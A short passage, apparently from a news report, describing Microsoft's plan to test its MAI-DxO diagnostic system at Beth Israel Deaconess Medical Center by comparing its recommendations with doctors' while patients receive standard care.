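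In its next study, Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The patients will receive standard care while the researchers compare the system's recommendations with those of doctors. This protects the patients and should show how often the AI and the doctors agree when the symptoms are real.
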